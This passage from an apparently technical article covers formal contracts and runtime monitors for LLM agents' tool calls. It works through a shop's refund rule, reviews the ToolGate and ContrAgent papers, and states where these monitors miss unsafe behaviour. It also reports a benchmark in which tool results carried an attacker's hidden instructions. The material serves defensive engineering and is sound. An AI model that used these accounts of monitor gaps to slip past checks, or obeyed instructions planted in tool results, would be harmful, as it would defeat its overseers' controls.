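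| t′ = t + a | Compare the $1 with the card statement | The service uses different units or pays twice |
| t′ = t for a repeated key | Send the identical request again with the same key | The service ignores the key |
| p′ = p | Compare the order's price before and after the refund | The refund removes an item from the order |

These tests cost a few dollars and cover several mistakes that broke the refund rule in earlier examples. The card statement is important because the shop's records could be wrong in the same way as its replies. But a developer who paid for the test order with one card would still miss the two-card bug.

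## Checking contracts while the agent runs, and proving with weaker ones

Live tests can make a contract more credible, but they can't show that it will hold on the next call. Developers who still doubt a contract can check it on every call while the agent runs. They can also replace it with a weaker contract that is more likely to be true, and prove the rule again.

### ToolGate: only checked results become facts

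Soteria, a monitor built by He and colleagues, aborts the task when a reply breaks a tool's contract. *ToolGate* describes a scaffold that continues the task but keeps the reply out of its trusted state, a list of typed facts such as "location: New York". The scaffold runs a tool only if the trusted state satisfies the tool's precondition. It then adds the result to the trusted state only if the result satisfies the tool's postcondition. Otherwise it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and runs the next suitable one. In the paper's example, a weather tool returns a temperature but no humidity, so the scaffold calls a second weather tool.

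The team tested ToolGate on two benchmarks with four models. These are GPT-5.2's average success rates on three groups of tasks that use live MCP servers:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| Without precondition checks | 52.5% |
| Without postcondition checks | 46.2% |
| Without contracts | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best alternative | 51.5% |

ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is only a few tasks. For example, the percentages imply that ToolGate completed 15 of 33 repository tasks and ToolChain* completed 13. Removing postcondition checks lowers ToolGate's results by more than this lead, which makes sense because an agent that mistakes an empty reply for progress wastes its remaining steps.

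ToolGate's contracts blocked 17.6% of calls before they ran and rejected the results of another 11.8%. More than half of the rejected results were empty. Rejecting empty results helps with searches, but a contract for looking up past refunds has to accept an empty list, because that is the correct result for an order with no refunds.

The paper also gives a theorem that the trusted state stays well typed and consistent if every contract is sound. The trusted state is the scaffold's own notes, and the theorem doesn't show that those notes are true. For example, a recorded refund total of $15 is well typed even if the true total is $35.

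### ContrAgent: contracts about the order of calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a monitor for rules that span several calls. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. Both are formulas in a logic that can express rules about the order of events, such as "no refund before an approval". ContrAgent treats each formula as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as events arrive.

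The paper's refund contract requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. Its automaton could look like this:

| Current state | After an approval | After a refund request up to $42 | After a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Failed | Failed |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Failed |

ContrAgent checks each request before the tool runs and blocks any that would lead to "Failed". A session that ends in "Waiting" also breaks the contract, because the approval never came.

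The main test used seven customer-service domains with 40 tasks each. Company procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
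| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But when the team replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from other models, ContrAgent caught about 75%. The paper attributes the misses to unsafe behavior the contracts didn't cover.

In the other three benchmarks, ContrAgent examined recorded runs. In one, tool results contained an attacker's hidden instructions, and contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. In another, ContrAgent flagged unsafe behaviour with 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall. The last measured compliance with written policies. Its 37 rules depended only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, because the team left out rules that, like the shop's refund rule, need facts from a company's database.

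### What a check on the reply misses

Neither set of tests deliberately included a tool that did one thing and reported another. ToolGate, like Soteria, would accept a valid confirmation number for a refund that the shop had paid twice. ContrAgent could keep a running total of refunds, but it would add up the amounts requested, not the amounts paid. ContrAgent would also miss a refund that removed the lamp from the order, unless a reply included the new price.

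A check can also come too late to prevent a tool's effects. ToolGate rejected 11.8% of results, but the tools that produced them had already run. ContrAgent can withhold a bad result from the model, but according to the paper, this does not undo what the tool did.

ToolGate's recovery method could even make things worse. Suppose the shop has refund tools for two payment companies. The first company pays the customer, but its reply lacks a confirmation number. The scaffold rejects the reply, marks the tool as failed and calls the other one, which pays the customer again. Trying a second tool is sensible for weather reports, but when a refund tool's reply is rejected, it is safer to stop, as Soteria does.

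A scaffold can check for hidden effects with a separate read, but that read may come from the same unreliable service. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that, after an unclear failure, reads the stored data and classifies the action as done, not done or unknown. It retries only actions it classifies as not done. At the highest fault level in their simulation, agents that retried blindly caused duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. The wrapper reduced both figures to 20%, with 25 runs in each group. The team acknowledges that the wrapper can fail when its read is out of date.

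A read from an independent source is stronger evidence. For example, the payment company's list of refunds could show that a refund was paid twice when the shop's ledger recorded it once. Even simple checks on replies are worth running, because when a contract fails visibly, they can stop the agent after one bad call rather than after a week of bad calls.

### How to weaken a contract

A weaker contract allows more outcomes, and the proof has to cover each of them:

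1. List the divergences that the tool might show, using its documentation, live tests and past incidents.
2. Add each one to the postcondition as another allowed outcome.
3. After each call, treat everything the tool might have touched as unknown, except where the contract still limits it.
4. Run the proof again.
5. If the proof fails, find a sequence of events that breaks the rule, change the scaffold to prevent it, and return to step 4.

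*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea a formal basis. It models a system's surroundings as a set of possible steps, adds extra steps and checks whether a safety property still holds. Its main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several patients. The machine must never fire an X-ray beam before a part called the flattener is in place. In the paper's model, the machine is safe if the operator picks a beam, presses enter, waits and then fires.

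The team then allowed for an operator who picks the electron beam, then goes back and switches to X-rays. In that case, the machine could fire before the flattener had moved into place. They changed the model so that the terminal ignored the keyboard until the flattener was ready. When they repeated the analysis, the repaired machine tolerated the same deviations as its safer predecessor, the Therac-20.

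Their program can calculate all the largest sets of extra steps that a system tolerates, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For a refund service, a short list of plausible divergences is more practical.

Developers should weaken an assumption no further than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, give the example of a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. Its specification assumed that the controller was always active. When that proved false, an earlier repair method dropped the assumption, along with the rule against granting access while inactive. Georgescu and colleagues show that the specification can keep all four original guarantees if it assumes only that the controller always becomes active again eventually.

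### The refund proof fails

For the refund tool, suppose the developer allows two divergences: a refund may take effect without a reply, and a lookup may return old data. As before, p is the order's price, t is the total refunded and a is the requested amount. For now, the scaffold issues every refund.

| Event | Original contract | Weaker contract |
|---|---|---|
| get_order returns | p_seen = p and t_seen = t | p_seen = p and t_seen ≤ t |
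| refund returns a confirmation | t′ = t + a | t′ = t + a |
| refund returns nothing | Not covered | t′ = t or t′ = t + a |

The price never changes after purchase, so even an old reply contains the right one. An old refund total can only be too low.

The original scaffold requests a refund if a ≤ p_seen − t_seen. To satisfy the refund tool's precondition, the proof needs a ≤ p − t. This no longer follows, because t may be larger than t_seen. The verifier could find this counterexample:

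p = 40, t = 35, t_seen = 15, a = 20

The request passes the check because 20 ≤ 25, and refunds reach $55, as in the earlier example of a lost reply and a lagging replica.

Adding the divergences separately shows that old lookups break the proof, even if every refund returns a confirmation. If replies are lost but lookups are fresh, the proof still works, because it needs only t′ ≤ t + a.

### First repair: a durable record of intent

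The scaffold can stop relying on t_seen by keeping its own total, r, in a database that survives crashes. Before sending a refund request, it checks that r + a ≤ p and adds a to r. It never subtracts the amount, whatever the reply. The proof now maintains t ≤ r ≤ p:

1. Before the request, t ≤ r ≤ p. For a new order, t = r = 0.
2. The scaffold continues only if r + a ≤ p, by its own code.
3. It saves r′ = r + a, so r′ ≤ p.
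4. After the call, t′ is either t or t + a, by the weaker contract.
5. In both cases t′ ≤ t + a ≤ r + a = r′ ≤ p.

The price is still p by the frame condition, so the rule holds. It also holds if the scaffold crashes between saving r′ and sending the request, because r has risen by then but t has not. The argument doesn't use t_seen or depend on whether a reply arrived.

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) use the same idea in a permission system whose core they checked in Lean. Their monitor deducts from an agent's quota before each call and never returns the deducted amount, even if the call fails. They contrast this with Dyad, an app builder that returns the quota when a message fails. Dyad's approach is more lenient toward users, but using it for refunds would require assuming that a reported failure means no money moved.

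Recording an action before performing it is an idea from databases. A database can undo a half-finished transaction, but agents' actions often have no predefined undo, as *LogAct* (2026) points out. *L3M* (2026) describes a verified scaffold that logs every effect before starting it, and cautions that this logging alone does not ensure that outside services perform each action exactly once.

### Second repair: a key for each operation

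With only the record, a customer whose refund request is lost never receives the money. The scaffold would have to send the request again, but then the customer could receive the refund twice, so line 4 would be false.

The scaffold therefore saves an idempotency key and the exact request along with each new total. It resends only that request, with that key, and stops resending before the key expires. The service has to guarantee that all copies of a request with the same key together pay out at most the requested amount, because, as Li showed, the scaffold can't always prevent duplicates on its own.

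For each intended refund k, let aₖ be the amount requested and xₖ the amount the customer actually receives. Then

t = Σ xₖ ≤ Σ aₖ = r ≤ p

The order in which the copies arrive doesn't matter, and neither does the number of replies that get lost. Order 1041 shows the difference:

| Event | Scaffold's record r | Real total t |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has refunded $15 | $15 | $15 |
| The scaffold records and requests $20. The shop pays, but the reply gets lost | $35 | $35 |
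| The scaffold resends the request with the same key | $35 | $35 |
| A lookup returns $15, and the model requests a new $20 refund. The scaffold refuses, because 35 + 20 > 40 | $35 | $35 |

### Third repair: a limit at the payment service

The proof still assumes that nobody else issues refunds. If a shop employee refunds $20 from an office computer, t rises but r does not. A conditional write could handle this if every refund used one. The payment company could also refuse any refund that would take the total above the amount it originally charged, c. If c = p, then t ≤ p no matter who requests the refund. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a similar check at the service immediately before an action takes effect.

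This limit would be enough to prove the rule without the other two repairs. But it would allow a duplicate $10 refund on order 1041, which the key prevents. It also gives the shop a second line of defence. If the scaffold issues every refund, the rule can fail only if both arguments have a false assumption:

| Assumption | Needed by the record and keys | Needed by the payment limit |
|---|---|---|
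| The order's price never falls after purchase | Yes | Yes |
| get_order returns the right price | Yes | No |
| The scaffold's database keeps r, and the scaffold handles one request per order at a time | Yes | No |
| Every refund goes through the scaffold | Yes | No |
| All copies with one key pay at most the requested amount | Yes | No |
| The payment company charged no more than the order's price | No | Yes |
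| All refunds go through the payment company, which enforces the limit even for simultaneous requests | No | Yes |

The payment limit also catches some mistakes that the developer never listed. If the refund tool switched from cents to dollars, the payment company would refuse to refund $2,000 on a $40 payment. But both arguments depend on the price staying the same. If a $20 refund also removes the lamp from order 1041, the price falls to $20 and neither defence helps, so a stable price is the most important assumption to check.

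### What weaker contracts cost

As the contracts get weaker, the repaired scaffold can guarantee less:

| What the tools may do | The customer receives an approved refund | Refunds never exceed the price | Requests never exceed the limit on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what their contracts say, and they always reply | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| Lose replies and return old totals | Not provable | Provable | Provable |
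| Anything | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |

When a contract is weakened to allow more outcomes, guarantees that a task will finish are the first to fail. An added outcome breaks a safety rule only if it causes harm, but it can break a guarantee of progress by letting nothing happen. For example, if the contract allows the service to lose every request, one possible run has no excess refund but also no payment.

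The developer can restore the promise with another assumption, for example that at least one retry succeeds within 24 hours. The deadline lets a monitor detect when this assumption fails. No finite record can disprove that a payment will arrive "eventually", so ContrAgent can only list such promises as unfulfilled when the session ends.

In the last row, the only provable rules are about the scaffold itself. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that their system dispatches a report at most once, and treat the mail tool's behaviour as an assumption. A rule about dispatches is still useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a customer receives only one copy, because the mail tool could send two in response to one request.

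### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

One view is that the guarantee is useful because it states its conditions. The repaired proof reduces "Can this agent overpay?" to seven assumptions that people can test, monitor or ask the payment company about. It also helps investigators locate faults. If refunds on order 1041 reach $55 while the scaffold's record shows $35, they can start with the payment service and the office computers. ContrAgent's reports also identify whether an assumption or a guarantee failed, but only if the failure appears in the calls and replies.

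The opposing view is that such guarantees can lead people to trust them more than their assumptions justify. Georgescu and colleagues warn that developers may choose assumptions because they make a proof possible, not because they describe the real environment. Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer limits what happens, including how much money the shop might lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that four earlier works on agent contracts treat the contract as trusted without auditing the implementation behind it.

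The first view is right about what developers can do with a proof, but the second probably better describes how others will read one. A manager who hears that refunds are "formally verified" is unlikely to ask when the idempotency keys expire. Knowing who was at fault also doesn't recover the money. Readers should trust a guarantee no more than the least-tested assumption it depends on, so they need to be able to find that assumption.

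### How to word the guarantee

Shivakumar and colleagues summarise their results in a table that lists each claim with its evidence and remaining premises. They state that every claim in the table depends on trusting the behaviour of external tools.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, labels 83 statements about a scaffold that Joshi built. Of these, 56 are "Tested", 12 are "Believed" and 15 are "Open", meaning unresolved or known to be false. The labels came from notes on earlier tests. When Joshi ran a 30-item checklist on the same scaffold, 11 items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. Some items failed even though their main statement was labelled "Tested", partly because a single item can cover several statements. A label should therefore specify exactly what was tested and when.

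The guarantee should also identify the version of each contract. *ToolContractGate* (2026) links every contract to the hash of an approved API document. The hash shows which document the developers used, but not whether the service behaves as the document describes.

The shop could word its guarantee like this:

> Total refunds on an order never exceed its price if the assumptions below hold. This does not guarantee that every customer receives a refund. The proof was run on 1 December 2026 for scaffold version 3.2.

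Part of the list might read:

| Assumption | Evidence | Date | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund leaves the order's price unchanged | One live $1 refund, with lookups before and after | 1 December 2026 | Refunds for broken items |
| A repeated key pays only once | One live request, sent twice | 1 December 2026 | Copies that arrive after the key expires |
| The payment company refuses refunds above the original charge | A $2 refund request on a $1 payment | 1 December 2026 | Simultaneous requests |
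| Every refund goes through the scaffold | Staff said so | 14 October 2026 | Refunds from office computers |

The shop should add a date for the next check and have the scaffold hold refunds for a person to review if that date passes without one. A manager could see that nobody has tested a refund for a broken lamp, the case in which the price might fall and both defences might fail.
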